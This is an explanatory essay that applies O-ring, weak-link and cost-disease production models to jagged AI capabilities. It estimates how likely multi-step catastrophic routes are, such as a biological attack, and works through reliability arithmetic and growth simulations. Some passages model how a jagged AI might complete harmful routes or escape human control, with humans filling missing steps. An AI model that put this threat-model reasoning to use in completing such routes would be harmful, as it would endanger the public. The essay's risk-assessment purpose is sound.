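# O-Ring and Bottleneck Models of Production as Models of AI Danger

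## Why economists' models were applied to AI danger

O-ring and bottleneck models are models of production in which every task has to go well, so one poor or scarce input limits the whole output. Economists built them to explain things like wages, firm size and the growth of countries. In the 2020s some economists applied them to artificial intelligence, mostly to ask how much it would speed up economic growth. The same reasoning now also bears on whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe.

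The models are relevant because current AI systems are far above human level at some tasks and poor at others, including a few that most children can manage. Many routes to catastrophe need several abilities at once. A biological attack, for example, would take planning, scientific knowledge and hands-on laboratory work. Suppose an AI system is superb at planning and science but hopeless in a laboratory. Anyone who concludes that its weakest ability puts the attack out of reach is relying on a model of production, knowingly or not. Such models rest on assumptions that may or may not hold when the product is a disaster.

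A capability is something an AI system can do to a stated standard, such as finding a software flaw or running a laboratory procedure. A system that succeeds once in twenty tries may have the capability under a lenient standard but not a strict one. A route is a specific sequence of steps that would lead to a harmful outcome, and each step requires one or more capabilities. The lagging capability is the one furthest below what the outcome requires, which need not be the thing AI systems are worst at in general. Gating occurs when one step that cannot yet be done prevents the outcome, however well the other steps go.

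Economists call inputs complements when more of one raises the value of the others, as with a surgeon and an anaesthetist, and substitutes when more of one can replace another, as with two taxi drivers. Believing in gating means believing that the capabilities along a route are complements and that the missing one has no substitute.

### Jagged ability

The usual word for the unevenness, "jagged", comes from an experiment on management consultants. The study began as a working paper in September 2023, according to Harvard D3's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). The published version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), describes how 758 people at Boston Consulting Group were randomly assigned to work with no AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. On 18 realistic tasks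 within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better solutions. On one complex managerial task chosen to lie beyond those abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than those without it.

The frontier in the title is the boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes their work worse. It is jagged because tasks that look about equally hard to a person fall on both sides of it. The experiment measured people working with a model, but later writers also describe a model by itself as having a jagged profile, meaning that some of its capabilities are far above human level and others far below it. The consultants knew this kind of work well and still could not easily see where the frontier ran, which is good reason to recheck any confident claim that AI cannot do a particular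 step of an attack.

Toner's talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (October 2025) brought the idea into policy debate and gave reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Developers can train a model intensively where they can reliably check its answers, as in mathematics and code, but much less easily in business strategy. Some work depends on context that nobody can give a model as text. Toner described a colleague at a Georgetown University policy research centre who manages grants through a confusing mix of finance portals, outdated guidance and people whose approval she needs. In some settings, adversaries are trying to make the system fail. Physical work is another source of unevenness. Toner gave the example of an experimental chemist who builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work, and builds another. A biological route might require similar tinkering.

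Toner thought AI could stay jagged and still be very disruptive in the short run, and could still overtake people at most things in the long run, so she did not offer any of this as reassurance. But jaggedness makes the order in which capabilities arrive, and the time between them, matter more than what AI can eventually do.

### Examples from late 2026

Tests with a simulated robot show how uneven language models' abilities can be. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten household and light industrial tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. Most of the models played the full melody on a toy piano in most episodes. But in 90 attempts at loading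 a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and was perfect on the piano, on an abacus and at fitting parts onto a cart. Human intuition is a poor guide to these profiles because a person who can play a melody on request can almost always put a plate in a rack.

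AI research itself is uneven in the same way. OpenAI's staff give a growing range of work to coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, and the company called the agents' performance uneven in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

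*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure this unevenness. It expresses each capability as a distance from a human average, in standard deviations (a measure of spread within a population), and then measures how widely those distances vary. In its example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual reasoning, so the index of jaggedness fell from 1.50 to 0.91. The weaker ability improved much more than the stronger one, though two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and the researchers meant them only to illustrate the method.

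Robot control is a more dramatic case of catching up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks relative performance on the company's own index. The leading ability on the index rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after growing 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. There had been no measurable progress on precision tasks in those twelve months, but then the leading system's odds on them rose 21-fold. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot systems, also reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, so the index does not measure how much work robots can do. But a forecaster who expected another year without progress on precision tasks would have been badly wrong within three months.

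### From the space shuttle to AI

O-ring models are named after a part that failed on the American space shuttle Challenger. An O-ring is a rubber ring that seals a joint, in this case a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Challenger launched in cold weather in January 1986, and the cold caused the O-rings to malfunction. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard, even though thousands of other components were sound.

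Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the Challenger accident to introduce a production function, a rule relating inputs to output, in which a mistake in any one task can sharply reduce the value of the whole product. For example, a garment with a slight flaw sells at half price, and a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can fail because of bad marketing. Kremer also assumed that more workers cannot make up for a lack of skill, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. He was trying to explain, among other things, why incomes differ so much between rich and poor countries.

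Three decades later, the economist Tyler Cowen applied the model to AI in an October 2024 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?* Cowen imagined a production process in which the AIs work at an IQ of 160 and the humans at 120. Under the O-ring model, the result would be close to 120, because the humans may fail to grasp the AIs' better ideas or may make the whole chain less reliable. Cowen allowed that cheap AI labour working long hours would raise total output somewhat, though perhaps not its quality, and he took the argument as one more reason to expect AI's productivity to spread slowly. He thought production by AIs alone was a distant prospect, if only because of law and regulation. Even then, the model might apply among the AIs. For example, if Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1, two models of that time, worked together, they might combine the faults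 of both.

Cowen wrote of processes in which each part has to work well that "many safety problems have that structure." The product he had in mind is a process that works, and an unreliable link makes it fail, so the remark is not reassuring. Challenger fits that description exactly, since NASA was trying to produce a safe flight. Making the model reassuring requires reversing it, so that the catastrophe is the product and the attacker or AI system is the firm that struggles to get every task right.

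The economist Charles Jones argues that "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest, could both delay the dangers of AI and speed them up. His essay is best known as an argument that weak links will slow growth from AI, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reads it that way. In a talk with his co-author Tonetti, which Princeton (2026) summarised, weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years, and the delay may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks, meaning threats to its survival. Yet Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also holds that weak links "may actually speed up the risks", because damage to one link can do great harm to the whole chain. These positions are compatible because the delay concerns AI that can do nearly everything the economy needs, while the faster risk comes from AI that is superhuman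 at one thing, such as software engineering, in the hands of someone who wants to do damage.

### The argument in three premises

In computer science, Morris and colleagues make a more direct version of the comforting argument. They observe that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, rarely rely on one narrow skill and require a system to combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. A highly jagged system may therefore be a specialist that still needs people to fill the gaps in a plan that spans several domains. They conclude that such a system "arguably" poses less risk of escaping human control than one with a smooth profile, and they call for empirical work on the question. But they also worry that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow domain might lack the common sense to use it safely, which could lead to accidents or help someone with bad intentions.

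Without the hedges, the comforting argument runs as follows:

1. The harmful outcome needs every step on the route.
2. AI systems cannot yet do one of those steps.
3. Nothing else supplies that step.

Conclusion: the outcome is out of reach for now.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all three premises about a route must accept the conclusion about that route. Critics can dispute only the premises or how widely the conclusion applies.

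Kremer's model supports the claim that every step is necessary, but it gives much less support to the claim that nothing else can supply a missing step. Kremer ruled out replacing a good chef with two mediocre ones, but the restaurant in his example can still hire a good chef. Similarly, an AI system that cannot do laboratory work might have help from a person who can. Toner expects combinations of humans and AIs to stay important for quite a long time because people can fill in where the AI is weak.

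The conclusion also applies to only one route to catastrophe at a time. Showing that catastrophe in general is out of reach would require defending the premises for every route, and the lagging capability differs between routes. A model's inability to put a plate in a dishwasher rack would not hinder it in an attack carried out entirely on computers. The qualifier "for now" also matters, because robot control improved suddenly in the autumn of 2026.

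The word "cannot" is also a problem, because neither it nor "can" accurately describes a model that succeeds only some of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in 61 of 100 episodes. Most of the abilities that matter for a dangerous route are probably like this. Estimating the chance that a route with several such steps succeeds requires a rule for combining the chances of the individual steps, and Kremer's production function is such a rule.

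## The O-ring production function

Kremer's function describes a firm whose product takes n tasks, such as installing the brakes in a car factory or waiting on tables in a restaurant. To keep things simple, one worker does each task. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

The variable k is capital, such as machines and buildings, and the exponent α (between 0 and 1) makes each extra unit of capital add less output than the one before. A team of n workers with one unit of capital produces nB, or B per worker, if everyone does every task perfectly. Each q measures how well one worker does, from 0 to 1. The function multiplies the q's together, so one worker with a q near zero brings the whole team's output close to zero.

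Kremer defines q as the expected percentage of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always takes 5% off the product's value. The firms in the model care only about averages, so they would pay these two workers the same. The simplest way to apply the function to a harmful route is to let q be the chance that a step succeeds and to assume that a failed step ends the attempt. Capital and B then drop out, and the chance of completing the route is the q's multiplied together.

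Two of Kremer's assumptions matter a lot here. The first is that workers' mistakes are independent, so one worker's error does not make another's more likely. The second is that quantity cannot replace quality within a single production chain, as with the two mediocre chefs. A firm can still replicate the whole chain as often as it likes, just as the owner of a mediocre restaurant can open another one like it. Similarly, under this model an attacker can run the whole route again after a failure.

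### Who works together, in what order, and on how many tasks

Suppose there are four workers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5, and two firms with two tasks each. If each firm hires one good worker and one poor one, each produces 45% of its potential output, for a total of 90% of one firm's potential. If one firm hires both good workers, the firms produce 81% and 25%, for a total of 106%. Sorting workers by skill gives the higher total whenever the two skill levels, a and b, differ, because a² + b² is then greater than 2ab.

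The labour market does this sorting without a planner. A reliable worker is worth more to a firm whose other workers are reliable, because a mistake there would destroy more output, so that firm bids the most for the next reliable worker. Kremer's examples include Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie, who played together, and secretaries at investment banks, who earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

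Small differences in skill then turn into large differences in output. With ten tasks and the same capital, a team at 99% produces about 1.5 times as much as a team at 95%. Firms also give more capital to the better team because that team wastes less, which widens the gap to almost 1.9 times if α is one third. Kremer could therefore explain huge income gaps between countries without assuming equally huge gaps in skill.

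The order of the steps doesn't change the product of the q's, but it does affect how much work a failure wastes. In a variant of the model, workers do the tasks one after another and discard a defective item before anyone does more work on it. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who had one assistant prepare the canvas and another paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself if their work was acceptable. A mistake at the end wastes all the earlier work, so the most reliable workers end up in the last stages. An attacker who fails at the last step of a route likewise loses the work put into all the earlier steps, while failing at the first step wastes little.

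Firms can also choose how complicated a product to make. A more complicated product is worth more, at least up to a point, but more tasks can go wrong. In Kremer's solution, firms add tasks until the proportional gain in value per task, B′(n)/B(n), has fallen to −log q. When errors are rare, −log q is roughly the error rate. So a team with q = 0.95 should add a task only if it raises the value per task by about 5%, while a team with q = 0.99 needs a gain of only about 1%. Kremer uses this to explain why rich countries make aircraft and poor countries make textiles. Higher reliability therefore makes existing chains succeed more often and makes longer chains worth trying.

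### A five-step route

Suppose a harmful route has five steps. An AI system succeeds at each of four steps 95% of the time, but at the remaining step only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the system completes the route 0.95⁴ × 0.10 = 8.1% of the time. Raising the four strong steps to 99% would increase this only to 9.6%. Raising the weak step to 50% instead would increase it to 41%.

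In the O-ring function, the same percentage improvement in any step raises output by the same amount, so it is not a strict weakest-link rule. For example, raising one strong step from 95% to 99.75% is a 5% improvement, and so is raising the weak step from 10% to 10.5%. Either change brings the whole route to 8.6%. The weak step matters most because it could improve tenfold, while a step at 95% can improve by only about 5% before it reaches certainty. Even perfecting all four strong steps would bring the route only to 10%.

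Reliability engineers have ways to measure this. Rausand's *Component Importance* explains Birnbaum's measure, which is how much a system's reliability changes when the reliability of one part changes slightly. If every part has to work, the measure equals the product of the other parts' reliabilities. In the five-step route, an extra percentage point on the weak step adds 0.81 points to the chance of success, while an extra point on a strong step adds only 0.09. Rausand also describes a part's "improvement potential", which is the gain from making it perfect. That gain is 73 points for the weak step and 0.4 for a strong one.

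Both measures identify the least reliable part, and Rausand recommends improving that part first. But neither measure reflects how hard the improvement is. Developers might raise reliability on a coding step from 95% to 99% in months but take years to raise it from 10% to 50% on a laboratory step, so the least reliable step may not be the next to improve.

Progress on the strong steps also increases the reward for fixing the weak one. With the other four steps at 95%, raising the weak step from 10% to 50% adds 33 points to the chance of success. With the other four at 50%, the same improvement adds only 2.5 points. Kremer makes a similar point about whole economies. If all machine maintenance workers and all bookkeepers became half as good at their jobs, output would fall by 75%, and so would the reward for becoming better at any other task. By contrast, a jagged AI system does almost every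 step well, so anyone who can supply the missing one gains a lot from doing so.

### Multiplying and taking the minimum

Under a strict weakest-link rule, output equals the smallest of the inputs. Economists call this a Leontief function, after the economist Wassily Leontief. A factory with 1,000 car bodies and 400 wheels can make 100 cars, and buying more bodies will not help at all. On the economists' scale for how easily one input can replace another, the elasticity of substitution, the minimum rule scores zero and the product rule scores one. The two rules give these results for a five-step route:

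| Success rates of the steps | Product rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 95%, one at 10% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Four at 99%, one at 10% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Four at 95%, one at 50% | 41% | 50% |
| All five at 95% | 77% | 95% |

Under either rule, a production process is no more reliable than its least reliable task. Under the product rule it is usually less reliable, because the other tasks can fail too.

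The product and minimum rules are easy to confuse because they agree when every part either works or doesn't. Engineers call a system that needs all its parts a series system. McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, represents a working part by 1 and a failed part by 0, which makes the product and the minimum the same number. If an AI system has no chance of doing one step, both rules give zero. The rules can give different results when the parts have probabilities of working. If a car's engine works with probability 0.95 and its transmission with probability 0.99, and the two are independent, then both work with probability of about 0.94, while the minimum is 0.95.

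According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, Germany's first ten V-1 missiles in the Second World War all failed, even though the developers had tried to use high-quality parts. The developers consulted the mathematician Robert Lusser, who worked out that the reliability of such a missile is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. A missile with enough parts can therefore be unreliable even if every part is good.

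According to the engineering handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, this rule applies only if the parts work or fail independently, at least until the first failure, and the first failure brings down the system. The rule also covers only systems that nobody repairs, or repairable systems up to their first failure. An AI agent that notices a mistake and corrects it does not meet these conditions.

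Analysts usually have a separate success rate for each step, and multiplying these rates assumes that the steps are independent. That assumption is not needed if each rate is measured among attempts that have reached that step. McGraw-Hill gives the example of a component whose heat affects the one next to it, so testing the second component separately would give a misleading estimate of its reliability. On a harmful route, a well-equipped attacker might do better than average at every step. The chance of completing the route would then be higher than the product of the average rates, though never higher than the lowest of those rates.

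The choice between using the product and using the minimum matters much more for long routes made up of fairly reliable steps than for short routes with one very unreliable step. The product is 8.1% and the minimum is 10% for the five-step route, compared with 37% and 99% for a route with a hundred steps at 99% each.

Another weakness of the minimum rule is that its result depends on how finely the work is divided. In Kremer's example, a waiter has a q of 0.97 if the whole job counts as one task, but about 0.99 on each task if taking orders, bringing food and handling payment count separately. The product is 0.97 either way, but the minimum rises to 0.99. Similarly, an analyst could split the 10% step of the five-step route into three steps at 46% each. The route would be as hard as before, but the minimum rule would raise its estimate of the chance of success from 10% to 46%. Anyone who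 names the "weakest step" of an attack should therefore say how much work counts as one step.

### Long chains

Collins (2013), in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, notes that if production takes ten tasks and workers succeed at each 95% of the time, they produce only 60% of what perfect workers would. Longer chains are much more sensitive to small errors. A hundred steps all succeed 37% of the time if each is 99% reliable, but 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. With a thousand steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%. This improvement would be barely noticeable on a test of single steps, so a long chain could go from practically impossible to fairly likely without AI systems gaining any obviously new capability.

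Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an overall success rate of 50%, this gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once accuracy is high, cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task about ten times as long.

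Real models do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then telling them at every turn which word's number to add to a running total, so the models needed no outside knowledge or plan of their own. When they answered without reasoning first, most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

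Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns, so their errors were not independent. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared several patterns of performance decline in nine mostly small or older models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant success rate per step fitted better than a straight-line decline or a sudden collapse. But in the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. For models like these, multiplying the success rates from the early steps would overestimate the chance of completing a long task.

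Researchers also debated whether the product rule holds for tasks that nobody has divided into steps. The research organisation METR had measured AI agents' success on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, and an agent could reach 99% reliability only on tasks about a seventieth as long as those it completes with 50% reliability. The idea fitted METR's data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes, from which the rule predicts 80% at about 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

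In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later withdrew the proposal because an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds. If so, agents are more likely to finish long tasks than the product rule implies.

But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow from the curves behind it, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. Across all tasks, it would succeed 63% of the time at ten steps and 47% at twenty. If every step in every task had the same chance of failure, success at twenty steps would be 63% squared, or 39%. The agent would therefore seem to become more reliable as it went along, even though its chance of failure never changed within any task.

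Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. Zhao analyzed repeated runs in an earlier release of METR's data and found evidence against a constant or falling failure rate for five leading models. That conclusion relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Longer tasks are clearly harder for AI agents, but a precise figure for a hundred-step route deserves little trust if it comes from multiplying single-step scores.

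A long chain also looks less bad if a partly correct result has some value. In *StepBench* (2026), models had to put the steps of a procedure in order. GPT-5.6-sol got the whole order right 86.8% of the time with two steps, but only 33.1% with nine or more. A score that gave credit for being close fell only from 86.8 to 76.6. Some of the orders marked wrong might also have worked, since it does not always matter which of two steps comes first.

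Kremer knew that real work often departs from the basic function. Tasks can differ in importance. For example, an orchestra's performance may depend more on the violinist than on the cellist. And if an aircraft has a backup pilot, one pilot's mistake may not be fatal. It then makes sense to pair the best pilot with the worst, whereas the O-ring function pairs workers of similar skill.

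## Weak links, cost disease and economic growth

Kremer compared teams, firms and countries at a single moment. Growth economists study what happens over decades as machines make some tasks far cheaper while others stay almost as slow as before. The American economist William Baumol worked out the basic logic of this in 1967, long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Baumol's cost disease

Imagine an economy of 100 workers who produce only cars and concerts. Each worker can make one car or play one concert a year, and people want one concert for every car, so 50 workers do each job. Car workers then become ten times as productive, but musicians don't, because a string quartet still needs four players for the whole piece. To keep cars and concerts equal, about nine people now make cars and 91 play music, and the economy produces about 91 of each instead of 50.

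Cost disease is the tendency for activities whose productivity grows slowly to take up a rising share of total cost. Suppose a concert used to cost as much as one car and now costs as much as ten, because concert halls have to match car factories' wages or lose their musicians. If people buy one concert for every car, concerts have gone from 50% of total cost to 91%. This doesn't make people poorer, since they now have more of both.

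But even if cars needed no labour at all, 100 workers could play only 100 concerts. The tenfold improvement in car-making raised output by 82%, and all later improvements in car-making together could add only another 10%. After that, the economy grows only as fast as musicians find ways to play more concerts.

The ceiling exists because people insist on one concert per car. If they were willing to give up concerts when cars became cheap, the economy could keep growing by making more cars.

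### What the elasticity does

Economists write the elasticity of substitution as σ (sigma) and often use a function in which it stays the same whatever the amounts. For three tasks it is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₃^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the amounts of each task and Y is total output. With σ = 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃). With σ = 2, it becomes (√Y₁ + √Y₂ + √Y₃)². The levels of output depend on the choice of units, so the comparisons that matter in this table run down each column:

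| Amounts of the three tasks | Output, σ = 0.5 | Third task's share of cost | Output, σ = 2 | Third task's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 33% | 9 | 33% |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.83 | 83% | 54 | 14% |
| 100, 100, 1 | 0.98 | 98% | 441 | 5% |
| Infinite, infinite, 1 | 1 | 100% | No limit | 0% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 3.3 | 33% | 90 | 33% |

With an elasticity of σ = 0.5, making two tasks infinite only triples output, from 1/3 to 1. Raising all three tasks from 1 to 10 increases output tenfold, to 10/3. With σ = 2, output can grow without limit even if the third task never improves. If the third task falls to zero, output is zero with σ = 0.5, but with σ = 2 the other two tasks, at 1 each, still produce 4.

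When σ is below one, the task that fails to improve takes up almost the whole budget, which is Baumol's cost disease. A task's cost share is also the percentage by which output rises when that task improves by 1%. With amounts of 10, 10 and 1 and σ = 0.5, a 1% improvement in the third task raises output by 0.83%, compared with 0.08% for either of the others. In Kremer's function, where σ is one, a 1% improvement always raises output by the same percentage, whichever task improves.

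Kremer's function has a ceiling too, but only because no q can exceed 1. A weak-link model (one with σ below one) has a ceiling even when output on some tasks can grow without limit, so it is a more natural way to model machines that become thousands of times faster than people at some things.

### From weak links to AI

Charles Jones made weak links a theme of growth economics in a 2011 paper on why some countries are much richer than others. He argued that a problem at one point in a chain of production can greatly reduce output if the inputs are complements. The damage also spreads because firms use each other's products. For example, expensive electricity reduces output in construction, which makes it harder to build the dams that would generate more electricity.

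In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this way of thinking to AI, which they treated as the latest stage of automation. As machines take over tasks, the same number of people share the remaining ones, so each gets more labour, and output can keep growing even if nobody becomes more skilled. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Charles Jones linked this result to Baumol. Labour can keep earning two thirds of GDP even as its share of tasks approaches zero, because the remaining tasks are scarce and essential. The result holds only as automation approaches 100% of tasks, so he was unsure whether it describes the American economy today.

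Radiology may be a small example of the same process. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones explains by the fact that they do more than read scans. If machines do 75% of the tasks in a job, the people who do the rest can become more valuable, but wages fall if machines do every task, as Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers.

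### A model with two layers

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on weak links is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a working paper whose March version they still label preliminary. In their model, tasks are complements, but machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task. The amount of a task that a firm gets done is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

Here Kᵢ is the capital (machines, buildings and software) that the firm uses for task i, and Lᵢ is the labour. Each ψ (psi) is how much of the task one unit of capital or labour can do. The firm uses whichever does the task more cheaply. If a machine costs as much as four workers but does the work of only three, the firm uses workers until a machine at that price can do the work of four.

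Weak links in this model are therefore permanent only if machines never become good enough at those tasks. The need for every task corresponds to the first premise of the argument about harmful routes. The choice between machine and person bears on the third premise, that nothing else supplies the missing step.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the economy. These estimates average about 0.3 in one literature review and run as high as 0.7 in other work. They should exceed σ because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks, which the outer layer of the model leaves out. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, their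 share should have risen as they became cheaper, as the cheap tasks' share does with σ = 2.

### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti find that automating a task raises productivity only after the switch, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. The switch itself adds nothing, because a firm makes it when the machine and the worker cost the same.

They measure productivity as total factor productivity, the part of growth that more capital and more labour do not explain. Its growth has two parts:

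Baseline growth + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, this comes to −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. The baseline of −0.1 combines people getting better at their tasks with leftover sources of growth. Under the paper's assumptions, the baseline could be no higher than this, and machines outpace people by at least 3.6 points.

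They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Machines and people improve exactly as they did in reality, but machines never take on a new task. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 disappears because of the cost disease. As the machines of 1950 get better at their existing tasks, those tasks become cheap, and capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with 42% in reality. Almost all the spending then goes on tasks done by people, where little improves. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of productivity growth in the car industry and 20% in the computer industry.

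Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, Princeton's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share of growth at around half. The 87% is a different measure, though it is easily mistaken for that share. Counting only the moment a task switches to machines gives a share of zero. The 87% also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast without new tasks to use them on, but Jones and Tonetti accept that research effort would presumably have shifted.

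### Measuring automation with ChatGPT

No statistical agency records what fraction of an economy's tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. The tool first listed the essential tasks in each industry, including only tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated, decade by decade, how much of each task machines had taken over. By these estimates, the average for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

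ChatGPT's estimates leave a lot of room for error. It is hard to say how automated the management of a car factory was in 1957, and a language model may give a confident percentage based on little evidence. The published instructions for the car industry even tell ChatGPT to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, presumably a leftover from the agricultural version. In January, Jones and Tonetti's paper carried a disclaimer calling the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the estimate many times and calculate margins of error.

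The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate. When Jones and Tonetti halve that rate, baseline growth could be as high as 1.1% a year, nearly all of the 1.2% total, and machines could outpace people by as little as 0.1 points instead of 3.6. They don't report the growth lost since 1950 in that case, so the 87% figure depends on the ChatGPT estimate. That figure is less sensitive to changes in σ. The loss is still at least 57% with σ at 0.1, and it is 134% with σ at 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

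The general claim that people still do scarce and essential work needs much less evidence than this. Jones observes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

### Infinite software and the 19% figure

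The constant-elasticity function also gives a simple formula for extreme automation. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of total cost and suddenly becomes infinitely productive. With σ below one, its term in the sum goes to zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5, infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones uses this example in talks. He presents it as a general rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share, but this is true only when the share is small and σ is about 0.5. With σ = 0.3, the value in the working paper, infinite software would raise GDP by 0.9%.

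Conversable Economist, citing Jones's published essay, reports that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by just 19%, and describes cognitive labour as 50% of economic inputs. But with σ = 0.3, a 50% share gives a gain of 35%. The working paper uses a smaller share, s = 1/3, because about two thirds of GDP goes to labour and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive work. GDP then rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 1.19, which they print as 1.18. A 50% share also gives 19% if σ is 0.2, so the figure could have come from either calculation.

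The choice of σ matters more than this discrepancy. Infinite productivity in a third of GDP raises output by 14% with σ = 0.25, 50% with σ = 0.5 and 238% with σ = 0.75. If σ were one, the gain would be infinite.

The formula also holds the output of every other task fixed. In the economy of cars and concerts, that would mean keeping the number of musicians at fifty. Infinitely productive car factories would then add nothing, because the whole gain came from car workers who became musicians. Similarly, if AI did all cognitive work, many office workers could move into care or construction and raise output there. The 19% is better understood as the effect before anyone changes jobs.

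### Two simulations of the future

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti model automation as a feedback loop. Firms spend part of their output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than people. Machines therefore take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to spend on research, though weak links slow this loop down.

One simulation extends the historical trend in American private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Such a mild effect has some precedent. American growth has stayed close to 2% a year since 1870, through electricity, engines and computers, and Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

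In the other simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones's slides from May 2026 show somewhat faster growth in both simulations, with 13% instead of 10% in the faster one.

Jones and Tonetti also consider three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks for ever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slower simulation, these outcomes are indistinguishable for 75 years. If productivity became infinite in 95% of tasks and people had to do the other 5% for ever, output would rise about 3.6-fold with σ = 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

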